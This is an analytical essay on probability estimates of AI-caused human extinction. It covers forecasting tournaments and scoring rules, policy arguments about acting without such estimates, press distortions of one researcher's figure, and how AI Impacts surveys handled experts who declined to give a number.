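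The calculation is sound, but it assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events. Luck therefore affects their scores separately, and one of them may get events that are easier to predict. Tournament organisers normally avoid this by asking everyone the same questions. F and G then give the same answers and get the same scores on 99% of them.

Suppose forecasters F and G both answer a question with a true probability of 0.5%, and F says 0.5% while G says 1%. F's Brier score is better by 0.000075 if the event doesn't happen and worse by about 0.0099 if it does. In 200 such questions, the event should happen about once, so F gains about 0.0149 from the other 199 and loses about 0.0099 on that one, a net gain of 0.005. The rest of the questionnaire adds no noise to this comparison.

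Let $\Delta$ be F's average advantage per question, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores on one question. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once

$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

On shared questions, $\Delta$ is unchanged, but $\sigma$ falls from about 0.28 to 0.00006 for the Brier score and from about 0.7 to 0.005 for the logarithmic score.

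| Forecasts needed for a 95% chance that F is ahead | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, with the constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same events, all with a true probability below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last two rows treat the difference in total scores as normally distributed. That is slightly generous, because only about five of the thousand or so unlikely events would happen. A more exact calculation for the bottom row gives about 1,400 with the logarithmic score and 1,000 with the Brier score. The organisers could choose those questions without knowing the true probabilities, by picking the ones to which G answers 1%.

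G's forecasts can also be tested without comparing them with F's. If G gives 1% to each of a thousand unrelated events that really have a 0.5% chance, about five will happen. If 1% were right for all of them, about ten should happen, and there would be only a 7% chance of five or fewer. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people who give 1% to one-in-a-million risks, but if someone gives 1% to 300 unrelated events and her forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. Their claim that no track record could reveal this habit is therefore wrong.

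Experts who decline to estimate the probability of extinction would have a stronger case if the probabilities in question were smaller. If a forecaster says one in 10,000 when the true probability is one in a million, detecting the error takes about 30,000 questions. The questions also have to be unrelated, because one financial crisis could make a thousand forecasts about bank failures all go wrong. Nobody has asked human experts anything like that many questions about rare events.

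Suppose a forecaster gives human extinction from AI a 1% chance, and her record shows that other events she gives a 1% chance, such as dam failures and coups, happen much less often than that. This would be a reason to suspect that her extinction figure is too high as well. It wouldn't show by how much, because she may overestimate the risk of dam failures and coups for reasons unrelated to AI. A perfect record on those events would be just as inconclusive, because she could still be wrong about superintelligence.

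### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Tetlock and two colleagues (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy is slow. They recommend also testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had already set out a method for this in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the median forecast of another group. They can score the forecasts without waiting until 2100 or relying on anyone being alive then.

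The obvious weakness of rewarding people for matching answers is that they could agree on a lazy one. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if all three answers match. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, no one can gain by changing only their own answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always works hard, and expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer, their best plan is to work hard too.

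In a more formal version, each forecaster receives a private signal about the true value $\theta$, and the signal is more precise the more effort she makes. She loses points for being far from $\theta$ and for being far from the average forecast, so her best choice is a weighted average of her estimates of $\theta$ and of the average forecast. Because the signals are unbiased, she expects other people's forecasts to centre on $\theta$. Both estimates therefore equal her own signal, and her best strategy is to report it honestly. This result depends on the signals being unbiased. If everyone's signal were ten percentage points too high, the forecasts would gather around the wrong figure and the forecasters would still win their prizes.

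Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that had answers. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed or failed basic checks. Each person answered ten questions about conditions on 30 June, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group was told that the five most accurate people would win $100 each, and another that the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win only by lottery.

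People who aimed at the truth and people who aimed at the panel did almost equally well. The researchers measured errors in units of the control group's spread, with lower scores meaning smaller errors. The median score was −0.53 for those who aimed at the truth, −0.52 for those who aimed at the panel and −0.34 for the control group, while 17 superforecasters scored −0.87. On a second measure, which also covered how uncertain people said they were, those aiming at the truth did slightly better (−0.61) than those aiming at the panel (−0.51).

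The experiment with 17 superforecasters is good evidence that predicting experts can stand in for predicting reality when the experts know the subject. Those superforecasters were competing for a prize that depended on real outcomes, and they could look up last week's Covid cases. A panel on AI extinction would have no such data or prize. Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of a dozen proven forecasters how each of 11 Covid policies, and two combinations of them, would change the number of American deaths. The forecasts converged, but their accuracy couldn't be measured because nobody could observe the same year with and without a policy.

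The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other people's forecasts. It published its median forecasts, including those for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these figures will anchor forecasts in any later round, because participants can look up the old median and adjust it slightly. Forecasts could then converge from one tournament to the next without anyone learning more about AI.

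The objection doesn't apply to the first round, but they also doubt that reciprocal scoring works there. It encourages effort on the assumption that effort brings people closer to the truth, and they doubt that it does here, because there is so little evidence to find. Participants would then have to guess one another's opinions some other way, and a prize for guessing well would reward them for knowing the other forecasters.

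### The tournament's short-term questions

The same tournament also included questions with much earlier deadlines. Its 169 participants were a mixture of superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate and disease. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* is a first check of the forecasts' accuracy.

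The superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups in the tournament, too small to be statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. As individuals, though, they did not beat either a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended existing trends. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and a forecaster who always expects more of the same is hard to beat on such questions.

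They did worse on AI. The institute compared the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
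| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists' forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, so both did badly. The logarithmic scores, −3.77 and −2.45, show the difference between them more clearly.

The specialists' better forecasts on the four questions are only weak evidence that their higher estimates of AI extinction also deserve more trust. Four questions are very few, and all four depended on AI improving faster than people expected. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts would count the AI surprises of recent years as one big correlated failure. Expecting rapid progress is also only one part of expecting extinction. On climate technology, the specialists were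 less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tested whether accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with beliefs about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants didn't cluster around high or low estimates of extinction risk, so the results give no reason to lean either way, even for people who think forecasting skill carries over to long-term risks.

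This is weak evidence that the skills are unrelated. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a forecaster who took part in Tetlock's original project, says it takes around 100 questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. With only 38 questions, luck makes up much of each person's score, which would hide a modest correlation. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the specialists at 9%.

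Another Forecasting Research Institute project asked 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their long-term estimates of extinction risk. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 20% picks a question she thinks has an even chance of resolving "yes", and says a "yes" would raise her estimate to 30%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 10% on a "no", because the two must average 20%. In 2030, other people can check whether she changes her estimate as she said she would. They would be checking only her reasoning, because someone who starts at 0.1% could follow the same rules and still end up far below her.

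### Scoring smaller disasters

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, the project with AI forecasters that Harford called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading AI models each search the web and submit probabilities with a short explanation and their main sources. They repeat this every week, and they also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

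AI forecasters remove one practical obstacle, since they can answer the thousand questions about unlikely events needed to tell F from G without fatigue affecting the answers. They have also become good at ordinary questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute found them statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark in July, and that they held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. The article, whose author works with one of the companies that build them, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches and says the models are sometimes overconfident and sometimes apply probability wrongly.

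Conditional questions matter more here than ordinary ones, and AIRO's estimates for faster and slower progress are answers to conditional questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models also share people's weakness at forecasting AI itself. Astral Codex Ten suggests that starting from a base rate, which usually works well, may be the wrong method for a technology that keeps departing from its past patterns.

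The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its human panel about AI catastrophes, in a survey that its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) dates to May and June. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' answers as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Both are below AIRO's limits of 0.5% and 5%, but this agreement could come from the anchoring that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about, because the models can search the web, where the experts' figures may be among the first things they find.

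AIRO could build a track record on smaller disasters. If the models give a 20% chance that AI will cause a billion pounds of damage in a given year, people will know soon after that year whether it did. The record would grow slowly, though, because fifty-two weekly forecasts of one event share one outcome, and a single attack that passes the billion-pound threshold may also pass several others. If the worst disaster never happens, a 0.5% forecast for 2030 will earn a Brier score of 0.000025 and a 0.3% forecast will earn 0.000009, a difference too small to justify preferring one forecaster to the other.

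The institute's researchers are also trying to test forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations, according to Astral Codex Ten. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows as many times as they like, which gives them the true probabilities that F was supposed to know. They can also score forecasts that a civilisation in the game will be wiped out, because they are still there afterwards. They hope to measure how much worse AI forecasters do on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, though nothing in Freeciv resembles a superintelligent machine that its players have built and can't control.

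## What policymakers and commentators can infer from a refusal

A government can't wait until 2100 to learn which forecaster was right about AI, so a minister still has to decide what to do when a leading computer scientist declines to estimate the chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think she should decide without any such estimate, even if other experts offer one. They argue this partly because of the poor evidence behind the estimates and partly because of what a democratic government owes its citizens.

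### What a government owes the people it restricts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a policymaker who acts on someone's odds of extinction has to explain those odds to the public, which she can do only if the forecaster has explained them to her. By contrast, someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby, an American horse race, doesn't have to give a reason, because gamblers can ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". An estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, given without reasons, is a belief of that kind.

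Their example is a restriction on open releases, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify. The restriction would mainly hurt people and companies that benefit from open models. The government would have to persuade them to accept it because of a speculative future risk, and an expert's hunch is unlikely to convince them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. These people usually argue from high estimates, so they must justify the estimates and address the suspicion that they are inflated. Many AI researchers entered the field because they believe AI can change the world, and people who already worry about existential risk may be more inclined to take up forecasting, so both groups may overestimate the risk. Forecasters might also underestimate it, but Narayanan and Kapoor set this aside because hardly anyone proposes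 to restrict freedom based on a low estimate.

This gives AI developers the benefit of the doubt, and it isn't obvious that they should have it. Véliz told The Irish Times that the people carrying most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions, and she compared those who gamble with other people's lives to the bankers of the 2008 financial crisis. If a company's product might kill bystanders, the bystanders can also demand a justification that reasonable people would accept, and "nobody knows the risk" is a poor one. Governments already make drug companies show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it. Whether AI developers should carry a similar burden is a political question, and an expert's refusal to estimate p(doom) doesn't support either side.

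### Policies that don't depend on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a place for forecasting, and said in October 2026 that they weren't trying to stop safety advocates from using probabilities. They particularly favour forecasts of AI's economic effects or its performance on tests, because forecasters can build a track record on those. Even these forecasts need careful reading. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. The question's detailed criteria defined a match by performance on graduate exams in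 mathematics, physics and computer science. They agreed with the 96% but thought an event defined so narrowly meant little for policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), argues that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophes in general. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost only $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state. Stronger defences against disease and hacking would be worth having even if AI never threatened humanity, and they would also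 hinder some of the ways it might.

The pandemic example is slightly awkward for their argument about legitimacy. Governments ignored those warnings even though numbers and a record of past pandemics supported them and acting on them would have cost little. A costly policy may need a good justification, but evidently governments can have one and still not adopt a policy that is cheap.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, makes a related case for ordinary safety engineering. She and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce some risk. She argues that laws can target specific, observable failures, so legislators don't have to judge stories about superintelligence.

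Some of these policies attract people with very different expectations. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) describes what the normal-technology camp and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, agree on. Both groups think that AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own, that developers should be open about their work and that independent auditors should check it. They also want to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. This is a mild limit on AI development, so policies that suit every estimate can still restrict some people.

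Yudkowsky would object to treating these efforts as one project. He says in Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to use it fairly are different problems and should have different names. A government could make excellent progress on vaccines, passwords and fair loans while doing very little about the risk from AI that can outwit it.

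### Whether ignorance cuts both ways

A reader who commented on the 2024 essay accepted that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice doesn't fully answer this. Any policy that costs more than its side benefits are worth fails their test, because it would be a loss if the risk were negligible. A minister who follows the test strictly will therefore choose as though the risk were close to zero. If the true chance of extinction were 30%, better vaccines would help but would be an inadequate response.

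An expert who says that nobody can estimate the risk contradicts herself if she adds that it is too small to act on, because the second claim is an estimate. She may say that she has seen no good reason to act, but a lack of evidence for a high probability is evidence for a low one only if people have looked where such evidence would have turned up.

*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* comes close to making this mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that few people have considered whether warnings of extinction might be "sincere but simply wrong". Their earlier essay argued that the estimates lack support, but an unsupported warning can still be right. To call the warnings wrong, they need a separate argument about AI. They have one, since they expect AI to be about as transformative as the industrial revolution, but anyone who relies on that argument is no longer neutral about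 the risk.

Not knowing the probability of extinction isn't a good reason for drastic action either. An expert who won't put any limit on the probability can't tell policymakers that it is high enough to justify a ban.

### The probability that an objection implies

Suppose a policy costs $C$, extinction would cost $L$, and the policy removes a fraction $r$ of the risk. If $p$ is the probability of extinction without the policy, the expected benefit is $r \times p \times L$, so the policy pays when

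$$p > \frac{C}{rL}.$$

Suppose a policy costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction, which has probability $p$ and would be a loss of 500 units. The policy's benefit is $0.1 \times p \times 500 = 50p$, which exceeds its cost when $p$ is above 2%. An expert who accepts these figures implies that $p is below 2% if she opposes the policy as a waste of money, and above 2% if she calls it good value. In either case, she contradicts herself if she also says that she can't put any limit on $p$.

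The figures are invented, and real disputes are often about the other terms in the formula.

| Change to the example | The policy pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Extinction costs 50,000 units | 0.02% |
| The policy removes only a hundredth of the risk | 20% |
| 60% chance of removing a tenth, 40% chance of adding a tenth | 10% |
| Side benefits worth 0.9 units | 0.2% |

How bad extinction would be depends on disputed values. Someone who counts only the people now alive will judge the loss far smaller than someone who also counts every generation that would have followed. Two experts who both think the risk is 1% could therefore disagree about whether to support the same policy.

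The policy's effects are just as uncertain. If a restriction is as likely to add to the risk as to remove the same amount, its expected benefit is zero and no probability of extinction can justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor make an objection of this kind when they claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. But if a policy's side benefits exceed 1 unit, it is worthwhile even at zero risk, and they are looking for policies like this.

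A person can also oppose the policy without doing that calculation. A juror may vote to acquit someone she thinks is probably guilty because the prosecution hasn't proved its case. An expert who cares about legitimacy may likewise oppose a restriction because its supporters haven't proved theirs, so her opposition doesn't put an upper limit on the probability she assigns to extinction. But courts favour the defendant because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. With extinction, failing to act may well be the worse mistake, so an expert who applies the juror's standard should explain why it suits this case.

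The probability $p$ also has to be the risk without the policy. A reader's comment on Hanania's article notes that some forecasters may be optimistic because they expect governments to restrict AI. If so, anyone who cites their low estimates as a reason against restrictions is arguing against what made those estimates low.

### Pascal's wager

The worse extinction is judged to be, the closer the threshold falls to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad, because it would prevent every life that might have followed, including simulated ones. A one-in-a-trillion risk could then outweigh any ordinary policy concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, Pascal's argument that it is rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite.

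The comparison is fair when the argument depends on a tiny probability and an enormous loss. Such arguments are also unhelpful because they support opposite policies. A ban on advanced AI might prevent AI from causing human extinction, but it might also stop people from building an AI that would have prevented extinction from another cause. If both losses are infinite, the calculation doesn't show which policy is better.

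Narayanan and Kapoor then extend their worry to a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills billions, which they say would imply drastic measures such as halting AI development. Acting on a 1% risk is not especially Pascalian, since homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that in a given year. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the 1% figure because no method supports it, and that objection would apply just as much if far fewer lives were at stake.

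An expert who has declined to put any bound on the probability of human extinction from AI can't accuse someone like Hubinger of making a Pascal's wager. She would have to believe that the probability is tiny to say that he is staking everything on a tiny probability.

### How numbers change in public use

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts. They say 15% is about a thousand times more than they would accept from an optimist, which puts their own limit at around 0.015%. In the example above, a policy costing 1 unit would return 7.5 units at Khan's figure and 0.0075 at theirs. If she took her number literally, she should have been far more alarmed than "techno-optimist" suggests.

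They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. Khan seems to have done both herself. A listener would have guessed a figure much lower than 15% from the label "techno-optimist" alone, and would have expected someone who gave that figure to be frightened.

Journalists changed Hubinger's number in other ways. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him accurately, but its headline is ambiguous, because a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone might mean a 10% chance that it gains the ability to, whether or not it ever does. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* also quotes him accurately, and correctly leaves Coxon's "by the end of the decade" without a percentage. But its subheading puts the chance slightly below the New York Jets' odds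 of reaching the American football playoffs, which makes the figure vivid but also makes it look as though it was calculated like betting odds.

The two deadlines are easy to confuse because "within the next decade" and "by the end of the decade" sound alike, but they differ by about six years. The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* first says three researchers had warned that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030, then a few sentences later gives Hubinger's estimate as covering ten years. The Irish Times credited the figure to a "whistleblower" and gave the deadline as the next men's football World Cup, in the summer of 2030.

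Other outlets were more careful. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reported that the figure was Hubinger's personal view and that Anthropic hadn't assigned a 10% probability to extinction. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* included his follow-up about the low risk from current models.

An expert who saw a lower bound for ten years treated as a forecast for the World Cup would have a decent reason to keep her own figure private, whether it was 0.1% or 40%.

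### What outsiders should do with the spread

Hanania, Véliz and Harford all write for people who can't judge the technical arguments themselves. Hanania starts from the sensible rule that when experts agree, outsiders can probably trust them, but he finds no such agreement about AI. In one survey he cites, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median estimate was 10%, and a quarter said 25% or more.

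People can disagree about a probability and still agree about what to do. If a policy is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 2%, people who estimate the risk at 10% and people who estimate it at 25% should all favour it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. That agreement would not be apparent from the spread of their probability estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, would tell policymakers to ignore surveys of this kind. One of Hanania's readers argues that a 2% risk and a 17% risk call for much the same response. This is true if the policy's threshold is 0.2%, because both risks exceed it, but not if the threshold is 10%.

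Véliz reads the same disagreement as a sign that the forecasts contain little information about the world. In The Irish Times, she writes that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes. She is more concerned with their effect on the public. Frightened people may freeze, or give power to those who don't deserve it in return for a promise of safety, and she thinks this makes the world more dangerous. Her warning is useful at any level of risk, particularly when the company offering protection is also creating the danger. But it can't show that the public is too frightened, because that depends on how large the danger is.

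Harford writes that people make forecasts for different purposes, including making small talk, getting attention and building a reputation. He retells a story from Véliz's book about an astrologer who accurately predicted a death at court. The prediction alarmed King Louis XI of France so much that he decided to execute the astrologer. When asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said it would come three days before the king's, and he lived. Harford suspects that swapping p(doom) figures may be a way to avoid serious conversations about how to regulate AI and prevent it from killing people.

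His question also applies to refusals. An expert may decline to give a number to protect a reputation for rigour, to stay out of the headlines or to avoid embarrassing an employer. She may also be sincere. Whatever her motive, a minister can still ask her about other things. A refusal leaves only $p$ blank in the threshold formula, and a computer scientist who cannot estimate $p$ may know a great deal about whether an audit would catch a dangerous model, which bears on $r$.

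### Reassurance and hidden alarm

Commentators can easily mistake an expert's dismissal of p(doom) for a dismissal of the danger. Yudkowsky is the clearest counterexample, since he dislikes the number and expects extinction. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal by two writers who say they have no special knowledge of AI, is a milder one. It calls most extinction scenarios far-fetched, which is closer to a near-zero estimate than to a refusal. But it still says governments should deal with AI's real risks, because software can do terrible damage without being self-aware. It also discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. Readers who took the article's title as a reason to relax would therefore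 misread it, even though it is sceptical about extinction.

The opposite mistake is to assume that experts who give no number are hiding their fear. Coxon offers some support for this assumption, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and that he hears "the same people express fear privately". Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried, as International Business Times reported. Both were describing people who build advanced AI for a living, so their testimony is a reason to wonder about an executive at Anthropic or OpenAI who won't answer, but almost no evidence about university professors. The assumption is also hard to disprove, because anyone who believes it can treat both calm and silence as concealment.

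How much a refusal should change a reader's mind depends on how often worried and unworried experts refuse. Suppose worried experts decline to give a number 30% of the time and unworried ones 20% of the time. A reader who thought an expert equally likely to be worried or unworried should raise the chance that she is worried to 60% after she declines. If the rates were reversed, the reader should lower it to 40%. A reader who knows nothing about the rates should leave it at 50%.

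## How surveys and tournaments have handled experts who give no number

Surveys usually can't show how often worried and unworried experts refuse to give a probability, because a person who declines leaves the organisers nothing to count. She may ignore the invitation, skip the question, or type a figure she doesn't believe to get to the next page. The published medians look much the same in each case, so a reader has to work out from the survey's design which of these options were open to her.

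### The newest AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest survey, sent out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had 1,580 respondents. According to second-hand reports, the median probability given for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, with quartiles of 1% and 25%.

Quartiles describe only the people who answered, so they don't show how many researchers were invited, saw the question or left it blank. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods published before the 2024 results, implies that tens of thousands of researchers were invited. If that means at least 20,000, at most about 8% of those invited took part, compared with 15% in 2023.

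It is also hard to tell whether opinion has shifted, because the two years can be compared only on the same wording. AI Impacts asked about extinction in three different ways in 2023, and one of those wordings already had a median of 10%. Most accounts of that survey give a median of 5%, which makes the later 10% look like a doubling.

### Who gave a number in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives far more detail about the 2023 survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected the names of researchers who had published the year before in any of six leading AI venues, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They offered each person $50 for about 16 minutes' work. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on risk wouldn't affect whether they took part.

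| Stage of the 2023 survey | People |
|---|---|
| Had a working email address | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Gave probabilities for the long-run effects of advanced AI | 2,704 |
| Gave a probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 2,637 |

AI Impacts assigned each of the 2,778 participants at random to one of three wordings of the extinction question. The most widely used wording drew 1,321 answers, and the other two drew 661 and 655. Summaries often mention only the 1,321, which makes it look as though more than half of the participants skipped the question, when most of those people had answered a different wording. Because the assignment was random, the 1,321 are a fair sample of everyone who took part.

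Across the three wordings, 141 participants have no usable answer. Two of them gave figures below 0 or above 100, which the researchers threw out, and 128 participants left before the end of the survey. If all 128 left before they reached the extinction question, only 11 people read it and chose not to answer. If they all left after it, 139 did. At most 5% of the participants, then, refused to answer.

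That is a very low rate for a question that several well-known computer scientists call unanswerable. Such people may be rare among AI researchers and conspicuous because journalists quote them. They may be willing to guess in private for $50 but not in public, where a guess can end up in a headline. They may also not have taken the survey. AI Impacts promised anonymity, so nobody can look up whether a particular researcher took part or gave a number.

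The 95% of participants who answered may not all have thought the question had a sound answer, since a researcher can give a number while believing, like Hinton, that any such number is a guess. AI Impacts also treats the figures as rough guesses, and thinks they matter mainly because people used to assume that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

### How a refusal can turn into a number

Participants in the 2023 survey could skip every question but one. For that one, they had to suppose that machines become able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". An expert who thought such numbers were baseless had to make some up or abandon the survey. At most 74 people abandoned it at that point. Anyone who entered 0% for the worst outcome just to move on looks the same in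 the data as someone who is certain that AI is safe.

The rule that the five answers add up to 100% also makes it awkward to enter a tiny probability. Someone who puts extinction at one in a million has to type 0.0001% and then adjust the other answers to match. Most people would presumably type 0. The separate extinction question had no such rule, but AI Impacts suspects that many of the answers of 0% and 1% stand for small fractions of a percent. This hardly affects the median, but readers can't tell from the survey who would say one in a thousand and who, like Booch, treats doom as practically impossible.

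Grace and colleagues removed written answers unless they thought the meaning was clear, in which case they converted them to numbers. For example, "<20" became 20, whereas lists of p(doom) values keep the "<" sign. An expert who says only that the risk is below 20% has given an upper limit, and her best guess might be 0.1%. If anyone answered the extinction question this way, the number recorded may be considerably higher than their best guess.

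### The people who stayed away

In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey. He declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" point of view and so encouraged the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He objected to the survey as a whole, which doesn't show whether he would have given a probability if asked differently.

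If Dietterich opened the survey to read it, he is one of the 492 people in the data who opened it and answered nothing. That group must also include people who were interrupted or decided that $50 wasn't enough. Together with the 141 participants who gave no usable answer, they make up 633 people, or 19% of everyone who opened the survey. This is the upper limit on the share who refused, and the true share is probably much smaller.

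AI Impacts argues that few of the 492 can have left because of the extinction questions. They could see only the first three pages before they had to answer something, and extinction first came up on the third. Half of the participants got questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. This is a fair answer to the charge that the survey was all about doom, but it doesn't account for people who already knew what the survey contained. Some may have known, because the 2022 survey had attracted a lot of publicity and the invitation linked to past results.

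More than 15,000 people never opened the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts tried to find out why people declined by including a link where they could explain, and twelve people used it. Two of them said one of their reasons was to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow down AI or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. AI Impacts concludes that such objections might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though it doubts the share is that high and says the effect on the results would be small anyway.

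The effect may not be small. Ten per cent of the 2023 non-respondents would be about 1,570 people, more than half as many as took part, and if most of them thought the risk was negligible, including them would noticeably lower the median. Twelve replies are far too few to show whether such a group exists.

Prominent researchers were also less likely to take part. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who did and didn't respond, and found that those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person they contacted. They say that seniority made little difference to people's answers, which is true when seniority is measured by citations but less clear when it is measured by years of experience. Of all participants, 58% gave the extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with 20 years or more in their field.

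### Why the 2023 mean is both 14.4% and 16.2%

Some writers give the average answer from 2023 as 14.4% and others as 16.2%. Both figures are correct, because they come from different wordings of the question.

| What AI Impacts asked about in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
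| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects of advanced AI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of participants gave very high answers. An outcome can't be more likely within the next 100 years than over all time, so it makes sense that the mean is lower for the 100-year question. The difference of 1.8 percentage points is small, and could also be due to chance in who received which question.

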